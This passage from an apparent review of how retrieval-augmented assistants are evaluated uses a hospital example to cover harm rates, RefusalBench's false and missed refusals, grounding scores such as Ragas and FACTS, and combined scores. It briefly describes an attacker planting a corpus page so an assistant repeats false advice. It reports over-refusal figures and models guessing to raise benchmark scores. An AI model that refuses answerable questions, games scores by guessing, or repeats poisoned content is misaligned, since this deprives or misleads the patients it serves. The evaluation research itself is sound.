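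GPT-4o started from almost the same unsafe rate as Gemma, but with safe documents its rate tripled while Gemma's fell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest unsafe rate with documents and the highest accuracy on harmless questions, so a low harm score does not always come from incompetence.

An and colleagues conclude that Gemma's safety was deceptive. The evidence points that way but doesn't quite prove it. If poor reading had removed 22.2% of the unsafe answers that Gemma would otherwise have given, its rate without that problem would have been

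2.2% / (1 − 0.222) ≈ 2.8%

which is still lower than its rate without documents. Poor reading can explain the whole result only if Gemma declined harmful questions for lack of information much more often than harmless ones. That is plausible, because the harmless questions always came with their answers and the harmful ones often did not. Sorting Gemma's refusals of harmful questions by reason would show whether it happened.

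### RefusalBench: questions that documents cannot answer

Harmful questions are a poor way to test whether a model refuses when it lacks information, since it may decline them for safety instead. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary questions and introduced flaws into them or their documents. It began with 100 questions that leading models could answer from a single Wikipedia passage, and another 100 that came with ten passages each, some of them irrelevant. Because models could answer the original questions, the researchers could attribute later failures to the flaws.

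Language models then altered each question or its passage, following one of 176 instructions. In one example, the original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asks about "the company", and the passage now also mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the question could refer to either one.

Each kind of flaw comes in low, medium and high intensity. A competent model should still answer at low intensity and refuse at the other two. The low-intensity questions therefore measure false refusals, and the rest measure missed refusals, where the model answers a question it should have declined.

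Four models wrote the alterations, and all four had to approve each one. This produced 1,600 test questions with one passage and 1,506 with ten. An expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the one-passage questions and 88.3% of the ten-passage questions, so even an ideal model would probably score somewhat below 100%.

Each model had to either answer the question or return a code for the kind of flaw. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions that a model refused with the right code. The table gives an invented hospital example of each kind of flaw and the average refusal accuracy of nine leading models from 2024 and 2025.

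| Flaw | Example | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The leaflet on driving omits the number of weeks | 88% | 29% |
| Contradiction | One paragraph gives six weeks and another gives eight | 83% | 42% |
| False premise | A patient asks for the opening hours of a Sunday clinic, but the leaflet says there is none | 53% | 53% |
| Opinion or prediction | A patient asks which of two knee braces looks better | 50% | 26% |
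| Ambiguity | A patient asks about "the operation", but the leaflet describes two | 31% | 38% |
| Wrong level of detail | A patient asks for the average recovery time, but the leaflet describes only two patients | 8% | 3% |

These figures are best read as approximate. The one-passage rates, weighted by number of questions, imply an overall average of about 53%, but the overall scores Muhamed and colleagues report for the same nine models average 58%.

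### Too many refusals or too few

Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models in all. The results for six of the leading ones show how differently they erred.

| Model | False refusals, one passage | Missed refusals, one passage | Refusal accuracy, one passage | False refusals, ten passages | Missed refusals, ten passages | Refusal accuracy, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% | 10.9% | 73.0% | 26.4% | 47.0% | 36.1% |
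| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 11.0% | 67.5% | 42.4% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 29.7% | 47.4% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 47.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 51.8% | 89.1% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| Nova Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 53.7% | 27.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest with ten, at only 47.4%. With one passage, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini had the fewest false refusals and the most missed refusals with one passage. Models that made fewer errors of one kind on the one-passage questions tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78).

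GPT-4o refused only 4.5% of the harmless questions in An and colleagues' test. This is consistent with the 62.8% on RefusalBench because the tests differ. An and colleagues asked ordinary questions and supplied unaltered paragraphs, while the answerable questions in RefusalBench all contain a slight flaw, and the prompt lists reasons to refuse. A false-refusal rate from RefusalBench shows how easily small defects cause a model to refuse, and the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

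### Knowing when to refuse and knowing why

Refusal accuracy combines two skills. A model has to detect that it should refuse, and then name the right reason:

refusal accuracy = (1 − missed refusal rate) × share of those refusals with the right reason

For GPT-4o with one passage, the combined measure is 0.957 × 0.541 ≈ 0.518. The model refused nearly every unanswerable question but gave the wrong reason almost half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused slightly fewer, 89.1%, but gave the right reason in about 82% of those cases. The combined measure penalises indiscriminate refusal. A system that responded to every question with the code for missing information would refuse every unanswerable question, but its refusal accuracy would be about 17%.

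Some of the wrong reasons matter little, however. When the text had the wrong level of detail, the models refused 94% of the time with one passage, but in 82% of cases they gave missing information as the reason, which seems fair. A leaflet that describes two patients does lack the average recovery time, so telling a patient that this information is missing does not mislead them. The average score of 8% for this flaw mostly reflects a strict division between categories.

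Answering when the text is flawed is a more serious failure. With one passage, the models answered half of the ambiguous questions that they should have declined. With ten passages, they answered 57% of the questions when the key information was missing, up from about 12% with one. The hospital's assistant would normally see several passages, so the poor ten-passage result is RefusalBench's closest evidence on the remedy question.

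With ten passages, GPT-4o had an unusually high refusal accuracy of 88.8% on missing information. This seems to reflect a tendency to give that reason for refusing more than an ability to detect when information is missing, because GPT-4o also refused 89.1% of the answerable questions and correctly labelled none of the questions with the wrong level of detail.

The reason for a refusal is still useful when somebody acts on it. Staff who learn that two leaflets contradict each other can correct them, and a patient who learns that her question was ambiguous can say which operation she meant. Neither can do much if told only that the information is unavailable.

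Larger models did not reliably score higher. The refusal accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the score for Meta's Llama 3.1 roughly tripled between 8 and 70 billion. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before answering added less than one percentage point. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised the OLMo models' scores by 2.8 points on average, but most of that gain came from one of the four sizes.

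*Abstain-R1* (2026) provides better evidence that training matters. It describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and then explain the problem. The model matched or beat much larger models without this training. Among those larger models, greater size or reasoning ability did not consistently improve results.

### Other tests and newer models

Muhamed and colleagues also describe earlier tests that use unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets covering six situations in which a model should abstain. That breadth helps in comparing models, but a hospital needs questions about its own leaflets. UAEval4RAG (2024) can generate unanswerable questions for any corpus. ELOQ (2025) focuses on questions where the retrieved document covers the right topic but lacks the answer. ELOQ calls these questions "out-of-scope",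 although declining one would be a lack-of-information refusal in the sense used here.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that most such tests classify the question and ignore differences between models. It instead examines why a particular model cannot answer. The distinction matters for retrieval because some models may be able to answer from memory a question that the documents do not answer. If the assistant can tell from memory that the herbal remedy is dangerous, the hospital's instruction determines whether it should say so.

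*HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that require several linked facts. Models can search for documents themselves, and the prompt doesn't tell them to refuse or give them a list of codes, so the test is closer to ordinary use than RefusalBench. A refusal counts as understanding only if it identifies the actual problem. Generic refusals and refusals that give a specific but wrong reason are scored as separate categories.

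*DeclineCraft* (2026) identifies another way of declining, which it calls premise denial, in which the model rejects an assumption in the question instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The benchmark's unanswerable questions draw on pages published after the models' knowledge cut-off, so they do have answers, and a premise denial will often be false. Premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to these questions when the system didn't use retrieval, 13.8% when it searched once, and 17.5% when it searched repeatedly.

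Retrieval made premise denials less common but did not eliminate them. With a single search, most model families produced more "I don't know" answers than premise denials, and only Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next still produced more denials. Such a model might tell a patient who asks about a medicine approved last month that no such medicine exists. An evaluator who counts every declined question as a correct refusal would score that reply as correct.

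## Scores for grounding: whether the answer follows from the documents

When a system answers a question instead of declining it, evaluators can check whether the documents support what it states. A common measure of this is the faithfulness score from Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems (Es, James and colleagues, 2023). The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists the score with the same formula.

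### Counting supported claims

Ragas computes the score in three steps:

1. A language model receives the question and the answer and rewrites the answer as short statements. Because it has the question, it can turn a reply such as "six weeks" into a full claim, "A patient may drive six weeks after a knee replacement."
2. A language model receives the statements and the retrieved documents. For each statement, it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict: yes if the documents support the statement, no if they don't.
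3. The software divides the number of supported statements, |V|, by the total number, |S|:

F = |V| / |S|

The toolkit's current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives the example of an answer that says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The supplied text gives the date as 14 March. Of the answer's two claims, the text supports the place but not the date, so the score is 0.5. Scoring doesn't require a reference answer from an expert, so a hospital could score every reply its assistant gives.

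Suppose a patient asks the assistant how to take her new blood thinner, and the reply contains ten claims. Nine match the leaflet, such as the advice to take the tablet at the same time every day. The tenth tells her to take two tablets a day when the leaflet says one. The score is

F = 9 / 10 = 0.9

The score would also be 0.9 if the dose were right and the only unsupported claim were that the clinic has free parking. Ragas counts every claim equally, so the score measures how much of the answer lacks support, not how much harm the unsupported part could do. The score also depends on the answer's length. If the assistant added ten accurate claims from the leaflet, the score would rise to 19/20, or 0.95, with the dose still wrong.

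Averaging over many answers makes the error even harder to see. If the wrong dose were the only unsupported claim in 100 answers of ten claims each, the mean would be 0.999. A mean of 0.9 could come from a system that adds one trivial unsupported detail to every answer, or from one that makes up every tenth answer entirely. The German orthopaedic chatbot's average of 0.853 could reflect either pattern. A hospital could reduce the problem by having a pharmacist list the most important kinds of claim, such as doses and interactions, and then reporting separately how many answers contain an unsupported claim of those kinds.

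### Classifiers, ratings and citations

Checking a claim against a document means deciding whether one text follows from another, a task researchers call entailment. It does not need a large language model. Ragas also lets evaluators use HHEM-2.1-Open, a small, free classifier that Vectara trained to detect unsupported text. *ARES* (2023) describes an alternative that trains a separate judge model for each of three scores, including grounding. It reports large accuracy gains over Ragas, but for the other two scores, which measure relevance.

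Other tools rate the whole answer rather than individual claims. Microsoft's developer documentation page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes a groundedness evaluator in which a language model scores the answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more passing by default. The model might well give the blood-thinner reply a 4, since nearly all of it matches the leaflet, and the wrong dose would then pass. A stricter version, Groundedness Pro, returns only true or false and should fail the reply if it detects the wrong dose. In *CCRS*, Muhamed (2025) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate from 0 to 100 how logically consistent the answer is with the documents.

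When an answer cites its sources, evaluators can also check the citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes a method that splits the answer into claims and pairs each claim with the sources it cites. Citation precision measures how well a claim's citations support it. Citation recall measures the strongest support each cited source gives to any claim that cites it. These scores catch an error that Ragas would miss. For example, an assistant might give the right advice on driving but cite the leaflet on hip replacements. The Ragas score would be perfect because some retrieved document supports the claim, but a patient who followed the citation would not find the advice there.

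### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark from Google, is stricter and fails a whole answer for one unsupported claim. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, built it from 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and run up to 32,000. The benchmark gives the model each document directly, with an instruction to use only that document, so a poor retriever cannot affect the score.

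The rule makes FACTS scores hard to compare with Ragas scores. If the documents supported 95% of a model's claims, and the errors fell independently of one another, the share of ten-claim answers with no error would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The same system could therefore score 0.95 on one scale and 60% on the other. The FACTS rule would fail the answer with the wrong dose, however long it was, but it would also fail the answer with the invented free parking.

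A model could do well under this rule by stating almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told in one sentence that it is clean but has challenges. The document supports that answer, but the user learns very little from it. Language models therefore also check whether each answer adequately addresses the request, and an answer that fails this check counts as inaccurate.

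Several language models judge each answer, and the benchmark averages their results, because a model tends to favour its own output. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the current version, FACTS Grounding v2, in December 2025. It keeps the same requests but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with a revised prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models. The table shows seven of them, with their scores on a separate test of answering factual questions from memory.

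| Model | Grounding (v2) | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Most of the grounding scores have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the models in second to fourth place are effectively tied. All seven models date from 2025.

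Newer models did not always score higher on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it had the best overall result across the four FACTS tests. A hospital that upgraded its model based on general benchmarks could end up with worse grounding.

### Answers that make no claims

A refusal makes no claim about the subject, so evaluators have to decide how to score it. The Ragas formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, and the documentation of the metric has no rule for this case. If a system refuses 20 of 100 questions and its other 80 answers average 0.80, the overall score is 0.80 if the evaluator leaves the refusals out, 0.84 if each counts as 1, and 0.64 if each counts as 0.

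Sometimes the first step extracts a claim from a refusal anyway, such as "The leaflets do not mention this remedy." A judge could call this claim supported, because the leaflets don't mention the remedy, or unsupported, because no sentence in them confirms it. In its guide *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, the software company Langfuse recommends telling the judge that such statements are not claims, since otherwise the system loses points for an honest refusal.

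Microsoft does not state a rule for refusals either, but it defines groundedness as adding nothing from outside the documents, so a plain refusal counts as grounded. Under FACTS Grounding, a refusal should fail because it does not address the request. That is reasonable there, because people wrote the requests to be answerable from the documents. If a hospital applied the same filter to the remedy question, which its leaflets don't cover, it would penalise the assistant for correctly declining to answer.

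### Grounded answers that are wrong or dangerous

An answer can get a perfect grounding score and still be false, as with the outdated leaflet on driving. For this reason, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey of the field, lists grounding and correctness as separate properties. If the retriever finds both the old leaflet, which gives six weeks, and a new one, which gives eight, a judge that checks claims one at a time may accept either answer.

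An attacker can plant a page in the corpus that supports a false answer. An assistant that repeats the page's advice word for word gets a grounding score of 1. If it adds a warning that the advice looks wrong, the score falls because no document supports the warning. A higher grounding score can therefore mean a less safe answer when an attacker has tampered with the corpus.

The score also does not fall when the supported content is harmful, like the toxic dose copied from the staff sheet. In RAG-Safety-Bench, the models that most often repeated harmful content from the supplied article were following their documents closely, which raises a grounding score.

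A grounding score also doesn't fall when an answer leaves out a warning. If the leaflet tells patients to take a painkiller three times a day but never with alcohol, and the assistant mentions only the three times a day, the leaflet still supports every claim in the answer. Microsoft describes groundedness as the precision side of an answer and offers a separate completeness score for the recall side, which compares the answer with a reference answer. That score would catch the omission only if the reference included the warning. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) proposes a completeness score that needs no reference answer, because a language model lists the aspects a good reply should cover. But the model derives the list from the question alone, so the list may not include alcohol if the patient didn't ask about it.

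A true answer can also score badly. If the assistant, based on its training, correctly tells the patient not to take the herbal remedy because it is dangerous with the blood thinner, the advice could protect him. But its grounding score is 0, the same as for the wrong answer that the combination is fine. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation of another claim-based tool, distinguishes claims that contradict the documents from claims that the documents can neither confirm nor refute. This would separate the wrong dose, which contradicts the leaflet, from a true statement that the leaflet omits, but it wouldn't separate the two answers about the remedy, since no leaflet covers it.

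The FACTS results show that a model can know more than another but score much lower on grounding. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% of questions correctly from memory, compared with 30.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its grounding score was only about half as high as Gemini's. This may be partly because a model that knows more has more to add beyond what a document says, but o3 could also have misread documents or failed to address requests.

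A strict score still suits a hospital that wants its assistant to keep to the leaflets, but the judge has to apply it strictly. Langfuse warns that judges tend to mark true statements as supported even when the documents don't contain them, unless the prompt forbids outside knowledge. Such a judge would give the advice about the remedy a score of 1, overstating how closely the system keeps to its documents.

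### Similarity and correctness scores

Evaluation reports often print similarity scores next to grounding scores, and readers can easily confuse them. The answer relevance score of Es and colleagues is an example. A language model writes several questions that the answer could be a reply to. An embedding model, like the one in a retriever, then compares each of them with the user's real question, and the score is the average similarity:

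AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

where q is the real question and q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones. "You may drive after six weeks" and "You may drive after two weeks" both lead back to the question of when she may drive, so the wrong answer scores about as well as the right one. The score isn't a share of anything, either. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of the Ragas metrics for the R programming language, notes that it can range from −1 to 1.

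Comparing the answer with a reference text has a similar weakness. Muhamed points out that measures of shared wording or meaning can't reliably penalise a plausible false statement, because it may differ from the true one in a single word. For example, "take one tablet" and "take two tablets" are nearly the same sentence.

The way an evaluator computes a correctness score can distort it too. Muhamed's version gives 70% of the weight to an exact match with the reference answer and 30% to a language model's rating. A correct answer worded differently from the reference therefore scores at most 0.3, so a system that writes full sentences could look much less accurate than one that gives the same facts in single words.

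### How well the judges agree with people

Es and colleagues checked Ragas against human judgments in 2023. They took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events and had ChatGPT answer a question about each one, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two people judged which answer was more faithful to the page, and they agreed in about 95% of cases. Ragas gave the higher score to the answer they chose 95% of the time. Agreement with the human judgments was 72% when ChatGPT instead rated each whole answer from 0 to 10, and 54%, barely above chance, when it picked the better of the two answers directly.

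This test was easy because the events were more recent than the model's training data, so an answer written without the page was likely to contain obvious inventions. Rating answers from 0 to 10 also produces ties, which the researchers broke at random, and that may account for much of the gap between 95% and 72%. Because the test only compared answers in pairs, it doesn't show that people would find support for 85% of the claims in answers with an average score of 0.85.

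Cheng and colleagues ran a harder, more recent test when they chose the judges for FACTS Grounding v2. They compared judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Their reported precision and recall imply that people accepted 252 answers as grounded and rejected 68, and that the two chosen judges made the following errors.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | 35 | 22 |
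| Grounded answers failed (of 252) | 42 | 69 |
| Share of all answers passed | 76.6% | 64.1% |

As judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 passed about a third. Most of the answers they failed were grounded (42 of 75 for Gemini and 69 of 115 for GPT-5), so staff who read only the failed answers would find a real problem in fewer than half of them. They would also miss every ungrounded answer that the judge passed.

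Both judges were also less accurate than a rule that passes every answer. That rule would be right for 78.8% of the answers, compared with 75.9% for Gemini and 71.6% for GPT-5. It would detect no ungrounded answers, so Cheng and colleagues compared judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies grounded answers and how well it identifies ungrounded ones. The chosen judges scored about 65 out of 100 on this measure, while the rule would score about 44.

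Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Gemini mislabelled 77 of the 320 answers, but it passed 76.6% overall, close to the 78.8% that people accepted. A grounding score may therefore be roughly right for a system as a whole even if the labels on individual answers are unreliable.

Changing the judges can also shift every system's score at once. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of FACTS Grounding, the best model scored 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of self-reported results, later listed 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently on that version. The released model scored 74.2% on v2. Results on the 320 answers suggest that most of this drop came from the judges. The three original judges, with the old prompt, would have passed 86% of those answers on average, while the two new judges, with the new prompt, passed 70%. People accepted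 79%, so the old judges were about 7 points too lenient and the new ones are about 9 points too strict.

Much of the change came from the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 passed 88% of the 320 answers with the old prompt and 64% with the new one, which Cheng and colleagues describe as only slightly modified. The new judges are better at separating grounded from ungrounded answers, so v2 is probably an improvement for ranking models. But a hospital should not take a FACTS score of 70% to mean that 30% of a model's answers contain something unsupported.

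### What splitting adds and what it breaks

Jacovi and colleagues tested how much it helps to check an answer in parts. They tried seven prompts with each of the three original judges on about 400 answers that people had labelled. With one prompt, the judge gave a verdict on the whole answer, and with another, it checked the answer span by span. The judges date from 2024, but the comparison between prompts is still informative.

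| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed, whole | Ungrounded answers passed, by span | Grounded answers failed, whole | Grounded answers failed, by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 21% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 79% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 65% | 1% | 10% |

The three judges accepted nearly every response when they assessed it as a whole. When they checked it span by span, they caught more unsupported claims and their macro-F1 rose, but they also rejected more grounded answers. Even with the best prompt for each judge, they passed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers.

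More false alarms are to be expected under a rule that fails an answer for one bad claim. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, then a fully grounded answer with ten claims fails with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The Ragas average is less sensitive to this, since each false alarm costs the answer only a tenth of its score.

Splitting an answer into claims causes other errors. The score depends on how finely the first step divides the answer. If Ragas had kept the Einstein sentence as one claim, the score would have been 0 instead of 0.5. If it had split the date into day, month and year, the score would have been 0.75, because only the day was wrong. Splitting can also remove a condition. "You may drive after six weeks if you can brake hard without pain" might become "You may drive after six weeks", which the leaflet doesn't support. And if the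 first step leaves out the wrong dose in the blood-thinner reply, the remaining nine claims give a perfect score.

Muhamed argues for rating whole answers partly because errors in extracting claims carry over into the final score. He compared his ratings with those of RAGChecker, a detailed claim-based tool, on six systems and 4,719 biomedical questions. His ratings distinguished the systems by faithfulness at least as well, at much lower cost. However, a score can tell systems apart without agreeing with human judgments, and results from Jacovi and colleagues suggest that a judge of the whole answer can miss most individual errors.

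Murugaraj and colleagues also score an answer by its claims, but check them more strictly than Ragas does. They use a single prompt to split the answer into claims and label each one. Partly supported claims count as unsupported, and names, places, organisations and dates must match the documents exactly. On 100 artificial answers to 20 questions, including answers written to be vague, off-topic or false, the strict score averaged 0.40 and the Ragas score 0.52. The researchers take this as a sign that Ragas is too permissive, but they did not compare either score with human labels, so the strict score could equally be too harsh. The details that must match exactly do not include doses, which a hospital would want to add first.

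## Combined scores and what they reward

A hospital that has measured harm, refusals and grounding separately still has to choose one assistant, and often no single assistant will score best on all three. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared 27 combinations of components and found that none was consistently best on both answerable and unanswerable questions across different document collections.

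Developers merge scores because one number can rank systems on a leaderboard, select a prompt automatically or serve as a training target. The merged number does not show which errors a system makes. The formula for merging also determines how much each kind of answer counts, such as how many useful answers make up for one dangerous answer, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately.

### A penalty for wrong answers

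A simple combined score covers only correctness and refusals. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 4,409 factual questions, built mainly at Meta. A correct answer earns 1 point, a missing answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the score is the average. Human graders can also give 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors. "Missing" includes "I don't know", a request for clarification and an empty reply caused by a system error.

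The size of the penalty determines when a model should answer. Suppose it has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > L / (1 + L)

Under the CRAG rule, the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If L is 3, this threshold rises to 75%. If there is no penalty, the threshold is 0, and even a wild guess can raise the expected score.

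The table shows two invented systems that each receive the same 100 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Answers half | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

With L = 1, the two systems tie even though one makes six times as many errors, because its 50 extra answers include 25 right and 25 wrong, which cancel out. With L = 3, that system scores below 0, the score an assistant would get by refusing every question.

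Such ties also occur in practice. When people graded commercial systems in 2024, ChatGPT Plus scored 41.5 and a Meta system scored 41.4. ChatGPT Plus was wrong on 25.0% of the questions and left 1.9% unanswered, while the Meta system was wrong on 16.0% and left 21.8% unanswered. With L = 3, ChatGPT Plus would have scored about −9 and the Meta system about +9.

The penalty can also reverse a conclusion about whether retrieval helps. Without documents, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly. With up to five web pages per question, it answered 35.9% correctly and 28.2% wrongly, so its CRAG score fell from 20.0 to 7.7. Retrieval would have raised the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a sixth of the credit for a right one. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), a study of fairness in retrieval-augmented systems, uses the CRAG questions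 but reports only the share answered correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo's result would count as an improvement by that measure.

The CRAG rule still gives very different replies the same score. Declining the driving question and declining the remedy question both score 0, and a wrong dose loses one point, the same as a wrong statement about parking.

### Harmful and harmless questions in one test

Suppose the hospital tests three assistants on 50 harmful and 50 harmless questions. An assistant earns a point for each harmful question it declines and each harmless question it answers correctly. The last column applies a minimum to each part. The assistant must decline at least 95% of the harmful questions and answer at least 50% of the harmless ones correctly.

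| Assistant | Harmful questions declined | Harmless questions answered correctly | Average | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | No |
| Cautious | 98% | 60% | 79% | Yes |
| Eager | 70% | 88% | 79% | No |

The average gives the cautious and eager assistants the same score, although the eager one failed to decline 15 harmful questions and the cautious one failed to decline only one. It also gives half marks to a useless assistant that refuses everything. If 90 of the 100 questions were harmful and the rates stayed the same, that assistant would earn 90% of the points and the eager one about 72%. Any combined score should therefore be reported alongside the score for refusing every question.

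The minimums exclude both the useless assistant and the eager one, but they don't rank the assistants that pass. A single answer can also decide the result for an assistant near a minimum. An assistant that declines 47 of the 50 harmful questions (94%) fails, while one that declines 48 (96%) passes.

Some researchers use the harmonic mean instead, which for two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b). It gives 0 to the assistant that refuses everything, since one of its scores is 0. But it gives the cautious assistant 74% and the eager one 78%. The harmonic mean rewards similar scores on both parts, and a hospital has no reason to want its assistant's safety and usefulness scores to be similar.

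### Trust-Score

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, average three scores:

Trust-Score = (refusals + correctness + citations) / 3

Each part of the combined score uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The refusal part averages two F1 scores, one for recognising questions that the documents can answer and one for recognising those they can't. The correctness part counts only expected claims that the documents contain, so a model gains nothing by adding facts from memory. The citation part measures how well the cited documents support the answer's statements. None of the parts measures harm.

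The always-refuse baseline for Trust-Score depends on the test set. On a set called QAMPARI, the documents could answer 295 of 1,000 questions, and one Llama 2 model refused them all. Its refusals had a precision of 70.5% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 82.7%. The F1 for answerable questions was 0, as were the correctness and citation parts, so the total was

(82.7 / 2 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 13.8

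A larger Llama 2 model that answered every question scored 10.3, because it got almost none of them right. On ASQA, where the documents contained answers to most of the questions, refusing every question scored only 8.8.

A system that refuses almost every question can get a much higher combined score than one that refuses them all. With two worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3-8B answered only 1.48% of the ASQA questions, about 14 out of 948, but still scored 39.4. When it instead wrote its answers without the documents and added citations afterwards, it answered 77.5% and scored 38.1. The first method scored 3.0 for correctness and 86.5 for citations, compared with 33.0 and 28.0 for the second. Refusals have no citations, so the 86.5 must come from the 14 or so answers alone. The average doesn't show that the first method left nearly every question unanswered.

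### The joint score and the Calibrated Refusal Score

Peng and colleagues' framework, UAEval4RAG, includes a joint score that depends on explicit weights:

joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

Correctness covers the answerable questions. The acceptable ratio is the share of unanswerable requests for which a language-model judge rates the system's response acceptable. For example, a clarifying question is an acceptable response to a vague request. A system that refuses everything gets no answerable questions right, so its combined score can be at most 30%.

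Peng and colleagues tried three prompts with the same retrieval components on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The default prompt gave 88.0% correctness and an acceptable ratio of 53.2%, for a joint score of 77.6%. A second prompt, which led to many more refusals, had lower correctness (74.8%) and a higher acceptable ratio (83.0%), but almost the same joint score, 77.3%. With equal weights, the second prompt would have scored 78.9% and the default 70.6%. The third prompt was higher than the other two on both measures, at 88.4% and 84.3%, so it would have had the highest joint score with any positive weights. On the harder Musique questions, however, the third prompt raised the acceptable ratio from 61.7% to 85.8% but lowered correctness from 49.0% to 44.0%, so the choice there depends on the weights.

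Safety also counts for less than the weights suggest. The unanswerable requests fall into six equally large categories, and only one consists of requests that could cause harm. That category contributes a sixth of 30%, or 5%, of the joint score. An assistant that responded unacceptably to every harmful request would lose 5 points out of 100, which it could recover by correctly answering about another 7% of the ordinary questions. Peng and colleagues say that no weights suit every system and that users should choose their own. But changing 0.7 and 0.3 would not be enough for the hospital, which would also need a separate weight for harmful requests.

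The Calibrated Refusal Score from RefusalBench is the plain average of answer accuracy on answerable questions and refusal accuracy on the others. On the one-passage questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had an answer accuracy of 57.7% and a refusal accuracy of 73.0%, for a combined score of about 65%. A refusal counts only if the model gives the right reason, so a system that always said information was missing would score only about 8%, half of its refusal accuracy of 17%. The equal weighting is still a choice, though, and the score doesn't distinguish a false refusal from a wrong answer to an answerable question.

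### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy-only scoring helps hallucinations persist. They compare two hypothetical models. Model A says when it is uncertain and never makes things up. Model B knows the same things but guesses whenever it is unsure. Some guesses will be right, so B scores higher on any test that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models like B.

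The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They say their analysis also applies to models that search for information. They think adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while most of the influential benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of those benchmarks to change.

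The comparison of A and B is hard to dispute, since it is the L = 0 case. It is less certain how much of the problem it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the argument but adds another cause, which is that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones. If so, models could keep making confident guesses even after the benchmarks changed.

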